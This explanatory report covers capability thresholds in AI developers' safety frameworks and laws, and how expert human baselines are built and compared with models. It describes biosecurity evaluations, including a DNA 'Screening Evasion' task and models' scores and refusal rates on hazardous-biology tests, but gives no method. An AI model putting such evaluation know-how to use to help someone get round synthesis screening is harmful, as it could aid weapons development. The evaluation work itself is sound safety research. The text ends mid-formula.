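# Capability thresholds for dangerous AI: expert human benchmarks and the minimum capability for serious harm

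## What is a capability threshold, and what is it for?

A capability threshold is a stated level of AI ability at which a developer or a law requires a further assessment, a safeguard or a decision. AI companies began publishing these thresholds in 2023. Most concern three abilities: helping people make biological or chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and automating AI research.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's policy on severe risks, sets two thresholds for each of these fields, High and Critical. OpenAI will not deploy a model that reaches High until it has sufficiently minimised the associated risks. A model that reaches Critical also needs safeguards during development, even if OpenAI does not plan to release it. In August 2026 OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out the Critical level in cybersecurity for a model named Astra; it had rated earlier models,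 including GPT-5.6 Sol, at High. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* placed the model at Critical, making it the first to receive that rating from the company. The paper reported that Astra, given suitable tools and access, could find unknown flaws in a wide range of strongly defended systems and turn them into working attacks without human direction.

### From a harm to a decision

A threshold like this is one step in a process that starts with a harm to avoid and a scenario that leads to it. The scenario requires some capability, which a test measures. A test cut-off, the score that counts as a sign that the model is at or near the threshold, turns the result into a yes or a no, and the decision follows.

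Developers work out the early links by threat modelling, a practice borrowed from cybersecurity and national security. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), an industry body's survey of its own members, describes two approaches. Analysts may start from a catastrophe, such as a cyberattack that causes a financial crash, and look for ways a model could help cause it, or they may start from what models can do and project how someone might misuse it. Google DeepMind sets its main thresholds, which it calls Critical Capability Levels (CCLs), by tracing the foreseeable paths to severe harm and finding the minimal set of capabilities a model would need to cause it.

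METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, has published a fill-in-the-blanks policy for developers whose models trail the leaders. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI* contains every link of the chain, here for chemical and biological weapons:

| Link | Content in METR's template |
|---|---|
| Harm | A catastrophe, for instance thousands of deaths or billions of dollars of damage |
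| Scenario | Someone without the relevant expertise uses a model to obtain and deploy a weapon |
| Capability | Enabling such a person to do it, or helping experts to develop a weapon of the worst kind |
| Test | Two cheap benchmarks on laboratory protocols, ProtocolQA and BioLP-Bench |
| Test cut-off | A blank for the developer to fill in, well below the scores of human experts (79% and 38.4%) |
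| Decision | If the model reaches the cut-off on either benchmark, tell the chief executive and an outside auditor, and begin full testing for hazardous capabilities |

The cut-off is deliberately low because METR regards simple benchmarks as only a rough proxy for dangerous ability. Models would probably have reached such a cut-off as early as 2024. The template lists a ProtocolQA score of 73.1% for OpenAI's o1-preview, six points below the experts, so o1-preview would probably have exceeded a cut-off well below the expert score. This would have led to a harder test, without implying that the model could help anyone build a weapon. In that test, people without expertise attempt safe tasks that resemble weapons work, some with the model and some without.

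Many company policies have a further stage. The Frontier Model Forum separates "enabling capability thresholds", which mark an ability that could lead to extreme harm if the developer did nothing, from thresholds for acceptable training or deployment, which the developer applies once safeguards are in place. A model can therefore exceed a capability threshold and still be deployed. The Forum calls this an "if-then" structure. It lets a company put off building costly protections until a model has the dangerous ability, but commits the company in advance to building them then.

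### Ability as a stand-in for risk

Other industries often limit risk directly by setting risk thresholds, which are stated limits on the probability and size of harm. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives examples from aviation and nuclear power. The United States requires aircraft designers to limit the probability of failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing to one in a billion per flight-hour. British nuclear regulators treat a risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year and as broadly acceptable below one in a million.

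Three terms help explain how a capability threshold can stand in for a risk threshold. Uplift is how much having the model increases a person's chance of completing a task. Testers measure it against a counterfactual baseline, which is what the same person could do without the model, using the other tools assumed to be available. A safeguard is a measure that keeps a model's abilities from causing harm, such as training the model to refuse, filtering its output, restricting who may use it, or protecting its files from theft.

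Suppose that a developer will accept no more than $100 million a year in extra damage from cybercrime because of its model. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, write the expected harm along one route of attack as

E[H] = N × P × h

where N is the number of attempts in a year, P the chance that an attempt succeeds, and h the harm done by each success. Let unskilled criminals make 1,000 attempts a year on mid-sized firms, let each success cost $1 million, and let the model change neither number. (All these figures are invented.) Every percentage point that the model adds to P then costs $10 million a year, and the developer reaches its limit at ten points. It can now write a capability threshold: if the model raises an unskilled attacker's success rate against such a firm by ten percentage points, it needs safeguards before release. Volunteers on a practice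 network can test that in a few weeks. Nobody has to estimate the damage afresh for each model.

The translation holds only if N and h stay the same. If the true number of attempts is 10,000 a year, the same ten points cost $1 billion, even though the volunteers' results are unchanged.

Developers accept this weakness because they can test ability before release, whereas risk depends on much that they cannot see. Koessler and colleagues note that past incidents are few, so estimates rest on models and expert judgement, and that the gravest events are the rarest. They add that companies know what their models can do and how customers use them, while governments hold the intelligence on hostile groups and on society's weak points. Anterola and colleagues met similar difficulties when they tried to put numbers into their own formula. For the present yearly damage from cybercrime, before any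 contribution from AI, they rely on an estimate of $500 billion with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. For biological weapons, they found the evidence too thin to support any quantitative limit.

A measurement of ability leaves out the other things that make an ability dangerous: how many people want to do harm, whether they can get the model, and how well their targets defend themselves. Anterola and colleagues account for access with a multiplier. It is 1 for a model open to the public through its developer's servers, below 1 for a model limited to vetted customers, and can be above 1 when the developer publishes the model's weights, the numbers that anyone needs to run and alter a copy. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) similarly criticizes company frameworks for setting out what developers must do as ability grows but including little about who may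 obtain it. Leaving these factors out can make thresholds too lax or too strict. Koessler and colleagues thought in 2024 that companies paid attention mostly to whether an ability could cause a catastrophe and too little to how likely that was, which tends to make thresholds too strict.

They had other reasons for wanting risk thresholds. Risk in any field can be measured in deaths or dollars, so a company can hold its cyber and biology rules to the same standard. With thresholds written in terms of ability, it may accept far more risk in one field than in another without anyone noticing. Setting a limit on risk in advance also makes it harder for a company to decide that the risk is acceptable once it has a finished model. But the limit gives the company a motive to produce low estimates, and the estimates are uncertain enough to allow this. They advised defining risk thresholds, using them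 to help set capability thresholds, and then relying mainly on the capability thresholds to make decisions. Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) reached much the same position, calling capability thresholds an effective compromise between limits on risk and limits on computing power. Computing power is the easiest of the three to measure but the least directly related to harm, and both papers recommend using it only as a first filter for deciding which models to examine.

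Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes a draft federal bill that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has shared with members of the US Congress. The bill would let the government seek to block a model only over a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. According to the law firm's summary, the draft specifies the size of the harm but gives no number for its probability, so a judge would still have to decide how likely the harm must be.

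### Comparison, uplift and outcome

Capability thresholds come in three main forms, and each calls for different evidence.

Some thresholds compare the model with people. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), the usual concern about AI research is that models could automate it "at an expert-human level". Meta has given "PhD level proficiency in biology" as an example of an ability that could enable a biological attack. Such a threshold needs a decision about who counts as an expert and a human baseline, which is the measured performance of a defined group of people on the same task as the model.

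Other thresholds concern uplift. A model reaches OpenAI's High threshold for biology and chemistry if it gives novices (people with a basic technical background) meaningful help in creating a known threat, compared with unlimited use of the tools available in 2021. The model need not match any expert, but testing whether it helps novices requires a trial with novices. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, from ailabwatch, points out that the wording does not specify whether the model must enable 0.01% of novices or all of them. In the formula above, the number of people helped differs ten-thousandfold between these two readings.

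A third group of thresholds refers to a real-world outcome. Under version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework (September 2025), a model reached the cyber threshold if it gave enough uplift with high-impact attacks to produce "additional expected harm at severe scale". Meta starts from a catastrophic outcome, describes the threat scenarios that would cause it, and assesses whether its model would uniquely enable one of them. Of the three groups, these thresholds are the closest to risk thresholds, and they are difficult to apply for the same reason, which is that no laboratory test measures expected harm.

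Real thresholds mix these forms, as DeepMind's does with uplift and outcome, and a few don't fit any of them neatly. OpenAI's High threshold for cybersecurity is defined by a feat, such as automating an entire operation against "reasonably hardened targets", and doesn't refer to any person's ability or to what attackers could already do. Anterola and colleagues compared the OpenAI and DeepMind cyber thresholds and concluded that one model could exceed OpenAI's but not DeepMind's. Two companies could therefore apply their own policies correctly and reach opposite conclusions about the same ability.

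The choice of baseline can also change where a threshold falls. In the Frontier Model Forum's mid-2025 survey, Anthropic measured pre-safeguard risk against a fixed 2023 baseline, while Microsoft, Meta and Amazon compared a model with the tools available at the time. A moving baseline keeps a company from restricting something that anyone can already download. It also permits what the Forum calls "risk creep", in which a series of models, each only slightly more dangerous than the last, adds up to a large increase in risk that no single comparison detects. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) criticizes most company frameworks for this and warns that it could gradually make intolerable risks seem normal. The criticism applies less to baselines fixed at 2021 or 2023, which become stricter in effect as models improve.

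### The company frameworks since 2023

METR introduced the idea of such policies in 2023. Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September of that year, and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) followed on 18 December. Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in 2024. At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated, and four more signed later. Under the commitments, a company could define its thresholds by ability, estimated risk, safeguards or the setting in which people would use the model.

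By December 2025 METR counted twelve companies that had published a policy of this kind. Nine of the policies contained capability thresholds: those of Amazon, Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The policies of Cohere, Naver and Nvidia had none. Eight of the twelve set conditions for halting development. Most described their thresholds in words, but xAI and Magic relied much more on benchmark scores. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six signatories of the Seoul commitments, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, as having published no framework.

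The count of twelve was still current in 2026. METR's *Featured Research* page still used it, as did Anterola and colleagues in July. The count depends somewhat on what qualifies, since the Frontier Model Forum had already written of "more than a dozen" firms in June 2025. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) reports new or fuller frameworks from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, but all five were already among METR's twelve. The Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, added that these frameworks sometimes lack quantitative thresholds.

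The larger change has been in the legal status of thresholds. California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) explains that the law requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and a model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations to publish a framework. The framework must describe the thresholds they use to judge whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI asks signatories to define measurable risk tiers in terms of capabilities, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a review of laws and bills up to June 2026 by the Washington think tank CSIS, found that the American state proposals that passed were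 the modest ones that mirror industry practice.

SB 53 lets companies set their own thresholds, and they keep revising them. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy, up to 3.4. Version 3.0, of February 2026, dropped cyberattacks from the categories for which the company might set a threshold. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi called the new text "a plan of action, not a set of commitments". OpenAI's thresholds may change too. In *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, Constantin (2026) reported in August that the company was rewriting the Preparedness Framework after Astra came close to the Critical level.

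## What counts as expert or world-class human performance?

Phrases such as "PhD level proficiency in biology" have no fixed meaning until someone specifies which people to compare the model with, which point in their range of scores to use, whether they work alone or together, what tools and time each side gets, and how much the model may cost to run. Depending on these choices, the same test result can count as below expert level or as better than any human.

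### Which people, and where among them

The best-known scale comes from *Levels of AGI* (2023), in which Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind graded progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with roughly the breadth of human mental ability. As *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) summarises it, a "Competent" system performs at the 50th percentile of skilled adults. "Expert" begins at the 90th percentile and "Virtuoso" at the 99th. A "Superhuman" system outperforms everyone.

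The word "skilled" matters a great deal here. Suppose that one adult in a thousand is a trained virologist, and that every virologist knows more virology than any non-virologist. The median virologist is then at the 99.95th percentile of all adults. A model that is Competent compared with virologists would be well past Virtuoso compared with the general public. *Shaping AI's Impact on Billions of Lives* (2024) omits the word from its summary of the scale, which describes a competent system as one that outperforms more than half of people.

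Other definitions of AGI compare systems with different groups of people. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) uses the "well-educated adult", while *From AGI to ASI* (2026) uses the median human on most cognitive tasks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) requires a system to outperform the 90th-percentile professional, as of 2025, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in each mainly non-physical occupation.

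Expertise can also be defined as a stage of skill rather than a rank among peers. *On the Evaluation of Engineering Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) cites the Dreyfus model of skill acquisition, which describes five stages from novice to expert. As people progress, they stop following rules and begin to act on an intuitive grasp of the situation. By this definition, everyone in a profession could be an expert, which is impossible if experts are those above the profession's 90th percentile.

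"World-class", meaning the level of the best few people or teams in a field, doesn't correspond to any single percentile. Its place on Morris and colleagues' scale depends on the size of the field. In a field of 300 people, only three are above the 99th percentile, so a Virtuoso system is world-class. In a field of 30,000, there are 300 people above that line and the best few may be far ahead of it, so world-class lies somewhere between Virtuoso and Superhuman. The Forecasting Research Institute's 90th percentile is well below world-class in most occupations, since one professional in ten does better. But a footnote to the same article describes a system that exceeds "the top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks, which is world-class or higher. A model could meet the main text's definition years before it met the footnote's.

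### Alone or together

A group of people can solve far more problems than its average member, as results on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, show. Each task contains a few pairs of coloured grids in which an unstated rule turns the first grid into the second, and the test-taker has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025), in *ARC-AGI-2*, tried out candidate tasks on 407 members of the public, who worked individually. Participants solved 62% of the test grids they attempted. The paper also gives an overall figure of 66%, and one of 75% when it groups the results by task. Each task in the final set was solved by at least two people.

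A model that scores 80% on this test is better than the average person by any of the three figures, but worse than people as a group, who together solved everything. A model that scores 70% is better than the average person by two of the figures and worse by the third. All of these comparisons are correct, and any of them could support a headline about "human-level" performance.

The group scored 100% because Chollet and colleagues removed every task that fewer than two people could solve. The score shows that each task is possible for people without special training, which is what the designers wanted to know, but it doesn't measure how well any individual did. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) uses a similar rule for a later test made of small interactive environments. Ten people try each environment, and it qualifies only if at least two of them complete it.

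Group baselines also rise with the size of the group. If each person solves a task with probability p, and their successes are independent, the chance that at least one of n people solves it is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If each person independently had a 62% chance of solving each task, three people would together solve about 95% of tasks and ten people more than 99.9%. Real groups gain more slowly because people tend to fail on the same hard tasks. *H-ARC* (2024) gave each task from the original version of ARC to about ten people recruited online, and 98.8% of the tasks were solved by at least one person. On *ARCANA* (2026), a test of analogical reasoning, the average person scored 69%, but 96% of the tasks were solved by at least two people. One ARCANA task drew on Kepler's second law of planetary motion. Only one of the six people who attempted it knew the law, and that person solved it. A group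 baseline therefore reflects the knowledge of the group's best-informed member. This is appropriate for comparing a model with a well-staffed laboratory but too demanding for comparing it with one scientist.

A model can work as a group too, because its developer can run it many times and combine the answers. At the 2025 world finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), where teams of three students share one computer, an OpenAI system solved all 12 problems and the best human team solved 11. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026), the system was an ensemble of general reasoning models, and one of them, GPT-5, solved 11 problems, the same number as the best human team.

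### Tools, time and cost

Samotsvety (2023), a group of forecasters, defined AGI by a conversation in which judges try to expose the machine. The machine must match a human who is in the top 5% and "has access to experts on various topics", a much stronger opponent than the same person without help. The model's tools matter as well. On 30 October 2026, OpenAI lowered Astra's published score on World Class Bio, a biology test run by the non-profit SecureBio, from 61.6% to 59.2%. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026) explains that Astra had been able to search the web, while the models it was compared with had not.

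Time limits tend to favour machines. At the 2026 AtCoder World Tour Finals in Tokyo, an OpenAI system beat 12 of the world's best competitive programmers on an open-ended optimisation problem. Przemysław Dębiak, who had beaten an OpenAI model the year before, guessed that people would need at least a few more days to match the score, though he stressed that this was very uncertain, according to Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026). If he is right, the system was far above world-class for a contest lasting hours or a couple of days, and roughly level with people who have a week. The longer period is the relevant one for many kinds of harm, because attackers rarely have to finish within a day.

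An AI system can compete under the same time limit as humans and still have an advantage. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ginsburg, 2026) describes a system that worked under the same limits on time, internet access and submissions as the contestants at the 2026 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI). It scored 535.4 out of 600, while the best human scored 498.27. But the paper sets no comparable limit on computing power, and the system generates, tests and refines a range of candidate solutions, which a single contestant can do only slowly.

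Definitions leave out cost more often than any other choice. In late 2024, a preview of OpenAI's o3 model scored 76% on ARC-AGI-1 at an estimated $200 per task, and 88% at an estimated $20,000 per task. Chollet and colleagues call this the first time a model passed the nominal human baseline on the test. They paid their own volunteers $115 to $150 for a 90-minute session plus $5 for each correct task, or no more than about $14 per solved grid. The Forecasting Research Institute's definition of AGI limits the cost of running the model to five times that of equivalent human labour. Neither o3 run would have come close to meeting this limit, even though the volunteers worked on harder tasks. *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025) is stricter still because it compares a machine with teams of experts who face the same price caps.

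People do not always cost less than AI. *AI defeats all programmers at international tournament* (Aliyeva, 2026) reports that the Japanese company Sakana AI spent about $1,300 to enter an AI agent in a four-hour AtCoder contest, where it finished ahead of 804 programmers. A cost limit is also more useful for forecasting effects on jobs than for judging danger, because an employer has little reason to pay five times a salary for the same work, but a well-funded attacker might pay that much.

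### The expert baselines in OpenAI's system cards

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which reports the model's test results, describes four tests that the company uses to judge whether a model has reached the High threshold for biology and chemistry. All four test whether the model can work out why laboratory work has gone wrong, and OpenAI based each cut-off on human experts' scores. Because Astra refuses some of the questions, OpenAI also calculates a score that counts every refusal as correct.

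| Test | Human comparison | Test cut-off | Astra | Astra, refusals counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting (322 questions) | 36 virology experts | 31% (80th percentile) | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| ProtocolQA, open-ended (108 questions) | 19 PhD scientists with over a year of laboratory work | 54% (80th percentile) | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting (60 questions) | Experts' most common answer | 80% (consensus) | 63.3% | 90.0% |
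| TroubleshootingBench (156 questions) | 12 PhD experts | 36.4% (80th percentile) | 48.4% | 63.5% |

Three of the cut-offs represent a single strong scientist. On a panel of 12, only two or three people score above the 80th percentile. This scientist would rank as Competent, not yet Expert, on the scale of Morris and colleagues, although OpenAI calls everyone on the panel an expert. Choosing the 80th percentile also makes the cut-off considerably harder to reach. In the virology test, which gives credit only for a complete and correct set of answers, the average expert scored 22.1%.

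The 80% cut-off for tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that people pick up in a laboratory and seldom write down, is a group score. OpenAI takes the experts' most common answer to each question, and this answer is right 80% of the time. The group does better than its typical member because experts who know the answer agree with one another, while those who are guessing spread their votes across the three wrong options. In the system card for o1, a model from 2024, OpenAI reported that the median expert scored 57% on the same test, and that every model it tested scored above the median expert and below the consensus. With a cut-off at the median, o1 would therefore have counted as having reached expert level.

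Whether Astra passes the cut-off depends on how refusals are counted. It scored 63.3%, which is above the median expert but below the expert consensus, or 90% with refusals counted as correct. GPT-Rosalind-6, which OpenAI released to approved biology organisations on 30 October 2026, uses the same weights as Astra but refuses fewer questions. Infobae reports that it refused 9.4% of this test, against Astra's 29.2%, and scored 78.3%, or 85% with refusals counted as correct. The five-point drop in the adjusted score suggests that Astra would have got some of its refused questions wrong. The unadjusted 78.3% is just under the cut-off. OpenAI obtained it by taking the model's most common answer in 32 attempts, so the test in effect compares a group of experts with a group of copies of the model.

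The *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) includes all four tests, and the model exceeded the cut-offs on three of them after adjustment, as Astra had. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, again includes tests for the High level in biology. Scores on these fell slightly, according to thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, but OpenAI kept the High rating. The High threshold is about helping novices, and whether a model that matches experts on such questions can do that is a separate problem.

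SecureBio uses a tougher standard, the best individual expert. Its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* found that GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, scored higher than any human specialist on each of SecureBio's knowledge tests. This is strong evidence that the model answers questions better than ordinary experts, but weaker evidence of world-class knowledge, because the best person on a panel of a few dozen may not be among the best in the world.

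OpenAI has no human scores to use as a benchmark for its Critical threshold. One of the tests asks a model to predict how single changes to a human protein called SHP2 will affect its function. OpenAI based the cut-off on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, who gave their opinion of what score would be worrying but did not attempt the task. People normally make these predictions with specialised software, so a score for unaided experts would be of little use, and it is more useful to compare the model with the best software they could use.

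### Contests as a measure of the best

Contestants have qualified by beating others, which members of expert panels usually have not. Contest results also show how quickly a model can move through the human range. The Decoder reports that OpenAI's system placed in the 49th percentile at the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI) in 2024 and in the 98th a year later, when only five of the 330 human contestants finished ahead of it. In 2026 Ginsburg's system, built on Nvidia's Nemotron models, outscored all the human contestants.

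Even so, the best contestants are not always the best people in the field. The Straits Times' *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top maths contest* (2026) reports that seven of 666 contestants got full marks at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad, and that two Chinese companies said their models had too. Contestants must be under 20, so a perfect score matches the best teenage mathematicians on these problems but is little evidence of how a model compares with leading research mathematicians. The AtCoder finalists have a better claim to be the best in the world at what they do. OpenAI's system solved all five problems in the algorithm division of those finals and scored 8,300 points, while the runner-up scored 4,300.

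Contests leave out much of what makes skilled work difficult. The organisers write the problem down, make sure that it has a solution or at least a clear way of scoring one, and mark the answer within hours. Dębiak said that AtCoder's algorithm problems require a great deal of thought but relatively little work to turn into a program. Professional programmers spend much of their time on the opposite kind of task, such as finding out what a customer wants or changing a large program without breaking it. Understanding AI accordingly noted that human programmers were not yet obsolete, even though it judged that people had probably lost their last realistic chance of winning such a contest. Someone trying to break into a company's network also has no problem statement and no assurance that a way in exists.

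Definitions of AGI that rely on a set of tests have a similar gap. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* criticises the definition used in a well-known forecasting question because it includes nothing about pursuing goals over long periods or reaching new scientific insights. The article argues that a model could satisfy this definition and still be unable to do most remote jobs.

### Uneven ability

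Human skills tend to come together, so someone who can design an experiment can usually also read its results. AI systems often lack this consistency. AlphaGo, which beat the best human players at the board game Go, is not competent at anything else. General models are broader but still uneven. *From AGI to ASI* predicts that the first system to reach the median human level across most tasks will already be superhuman on many of them.

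The unevenness can appear within a single job. The virology test and ProtocolQA are both about diagnosing failed laboratory work, but Astra scored nearly 25 points above the 80th-percentile expert on the virology test and almost 13 points below on ProtocolQA. Averages can hide this. Astra's unadjusted scores on the four tests average 52.2%, above the cut-offs' average of 50.4%, but it was below the cut-off on two of the tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reports a similar pattern in protein science. The company's latest models matched or beat specialised software on most tasks but had a clear weakness in predicting a protein's complete structure.

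One remedy is to count the areas in which a model outperforms people instead of averaging its scores. For each family of tasks, *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* divides the model's lead over a team of experts by the uncertainty in that lead. A family counts only if the result is above a set value, such as two, and the final measure is the share of families that count. The Forecasting Research Institute's requirement of 90% of the tasks in every occupation works in a similar way. Both methods require a decision about how many failures to allow, which vaguer definitions leave open. For example, a forecast by the AI Futures Project describes AGI as matching top human experts at "virtually all cognitive tasks", and a reader objected that nobody had said what "virtually" meant.

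A model can score higher than an expert on average and still be less likely to complete a whole project. In an invented example, a project has ten independent steps, all of which must succeed. A human expert succeeds at each step 85% of the time. A model succeeds 99% of the time at nine of the steps but only 10% of the time at the last. The model's average is 90%, but it completes the project only about 9% of the time, compared with about 20% for the expert. If the expert uses the model for the first nine steps and does the last one without it, they succeed about 78% of the time. A threshold for what a model can do alone therefore depends on its weakest necessary skill, while a threshold for uplift depends on whether the person using the model can supply what it lacks.

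## How are human baselines measured, and how reliable are they?

Three of the four expert cut-offs in OpenAI's system card for Astra come from panels of 12 to 36 people. To build this kind of human baseline, researchers recruit people from the group it is meant to represent (the reference population), check their expertise, pay them, and set them the same task as the model, with comparable tools. They then score the work and report how widely the scores vary. Mistakes at most of these steps lower the human score, which makes the model look better.

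### A baseline study from start to finish

*ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) describes the whole process for a test of AI agents, which are models that can run programs and use other software. The test has three tasks involving DNA. Fragment Design requires short pieces of DNA that a supplier could make and that would join into a longer sequence. Liquid Handling Robot requires a program that makes a laboratory robot join such pieces. Screening Evasion requires pieces that suppliers' safety checks would not recognise.

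The researchers recruited biologists with a doctorate or equivalent industry experience. Participants also needed at least a year of molecular biology lab work and two years of Python programming, and the researchers checked their résumés. Each completed task paid $200 and had a five-hour limit, so the pay was $40 an hour for someone who used all the time. Participants could search the internet but not use AI. To enforce this, the researchers took screenshots through the freelancing platform Upwork and compared the submissions with AI-written answers. The experts worked for a total of 175 hours. Eight models then attempted each task ten times, and software marked their answers, giving partial credit.

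| Task | Experts scored | Expert average (± standard error) | Range of model averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fragment Design | 12 | 33% ± 12 | 70% to 100% |
| Screening Evasion | 13 | 22% ± 7 | 39% to 78% (four models) |
| Liquid Handling Robot | 9 | 20% ± 9 | 51% to 100% |

The standard error indicates how much the average would typically change if the researchers repeated the study with different experts. The standard errors here are large because the experts' scores varied so much. On Fragment Design, the published averages and percentiles imply that seven of the twelve experts scored zero or close to it, four scored about 75%, and one got full marks, so nobody scored near the average of 33%. Liu and colleagues report that every model outperformed the median expert, but the median expert's score on this task was close to zero.

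Percentiles are unstable with so few people. The model Kimi K2.5 scored 75% on Fragment Design and ranked at the 58th percentile of the experts, while Qwen3.5 scored 76% and ranked at the 92nd. The one-point difference put Qwen3.5 ahead of the four experts who had scored about 75%.

Liu and colleagues found errors in both biology and programming among the experts' submissions, even after correcting simple slips such as bad indentation. They suspect the test's format was partly responsible. A biologist designing DNA fragments would normally use a dedicated web tool or work by hand, but the study asked for a Python script. The researchers also think the experts would have done better with feedback after their first task.

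Elicitation is the work of bringing out the most a model can do, including through prompting, tools and computing time. The models in this study had more of it than the people did. Liu and colleagues refined the models' prompts over several versions but gave the experts an early one. That version contained more hints about the biology, but for Fragment Design it asked for a program that would work on any DNA sequence. A model had to submit only the pieces for the sequence it was given, and could inspect them before submitting.

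Refusals further complicate the comparison because the scores exclude attempts in which a model refused to help. Claude Opus 4.6 refused 58% of its attempts at Fragment Design and scored 100% on the rest. Three models refused Screening Evasion every time, and a fourth refused at least 90% of the time, so the claim that all eight models outperformed the median expert on all three tasks applies to only four.

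The models' lead probably isn't due to chance in which experts were chosen. A 95% confidence interval for the experts' average on Fragment Design runs from roughly 7% to 59%, and even the upper end is below the weakest model's score. The study is good evidence that these models outperform many biologists who can program when the work is set as a programming exercise, but much weaker evidence about biologists who use their usual tools.

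### Matching questions to experts

For the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), the virology troubleshooting test in OpenAI's system cards, SecureBio gave its experts questions from their own specialities. According to SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*, 68 virologists, averaging almost six years of research experience, contributed more than 500 questions based on problems they had met in the laboratory. Other experts reviewed and edited the questions without knowing who had written them. SecureBio then removed questions that failed review or that non-experts could answer by searching the web. That left 322 questions, 221 of them with an image.

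Virologists answered questions matched to the methods they said they knew best. They had not written or reviewed any of those questions (AI Frontiers, *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills*, 2025). They averaged 22.1%, while OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% on the full test in 2025. SecureBio compared o3 with each virologist on only the questions that person had answered, and o3 outperformed 94% of the virologists.

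Matching questions to each virologist's specialities makes the comparison harder for the model, because virologists would presumably have scored even lower on questions from outside their fields. The matching depends on virologists judging their own expertise correctly. SecureBio was surprised by how low the virologists' scores were. Each answer in the key is one that a few virologists agreed on, and individual experts were poor at predicting what their colleagues would agree on. SecureBio suggests that models do better because their training data contain the views of the whole field. The test therefore measures agreement with expert consensus, which is usually but not always correct. SecureBio noticed a few questions on which models consistently disagreed with the key.

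Scores are hard to reduce to a single cut-off when people answer different questions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 33.6% on the full test, above the 31% that OpenAI uses to represent the 80th-percentile virologist. But SecureBio compared the model with virologists on matched questions and placed it at the 75th percentile. The results probably differ because some virologists had easier questions than others, which only the matched comparison takes into account.

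Small sets of questions also add noise. Suppose a virologist would get 22% of all possible questions right but answers only 30. The standard error of the score is √(0.22 × 0.78 / 30), or about 7.6 points, so a score of 30% could easily be luck. In an extreme case, SecureBio (2026) tested a pre-release version of GPT-5.5 on World Class Bio, its test of knowledge that only a handful of specialists have. The model outscored every expert except one, who had answered only two questions.

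The same version of GPT-5.5 scored 52.0% on the VCT and became the second model, after Gemini 3.1 Pro, to outperform every virologist in the baseline. SecureBio later measured GPT-5.6 Sol at about 54%. Any model that outperforms everyone in the sample ranks at the 100th percentile, whatever its lead, so the human percentile can no longer distinguish between these models, though the test score still can because almost half of the marks remain.

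### Human time as the unit

Scores on different tests have no common scale, and a test that suits current models would have been impossible for the models of 2019. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) proposes a common unit, the time a skilled person needs to complete a task. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in this unit, that it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. The human baseline here measures how difficult each task is, rather than setting a score for the model to beat.

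The first version of METR's test suite had 170 tasks, mostly in software, that took people from about a second to 30 hours. METR timed professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity with an average of about five years of experience. For most of the longer tasks, these professionals worked in the same computer environment as the models while METR recorded their screens and audio to prevent cheating, and they earned bonuses for succeeding and for being faster than others. METR set the length of each task at the geometric mean of the successful times. If two people take one hour and four hours, the geometric mean is two hours, the square root of one times four.

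Each model attempts each task about eight times. For each model, Kwa and colleagues then fit the curve

P(success) = σ(β × (log h − log t))

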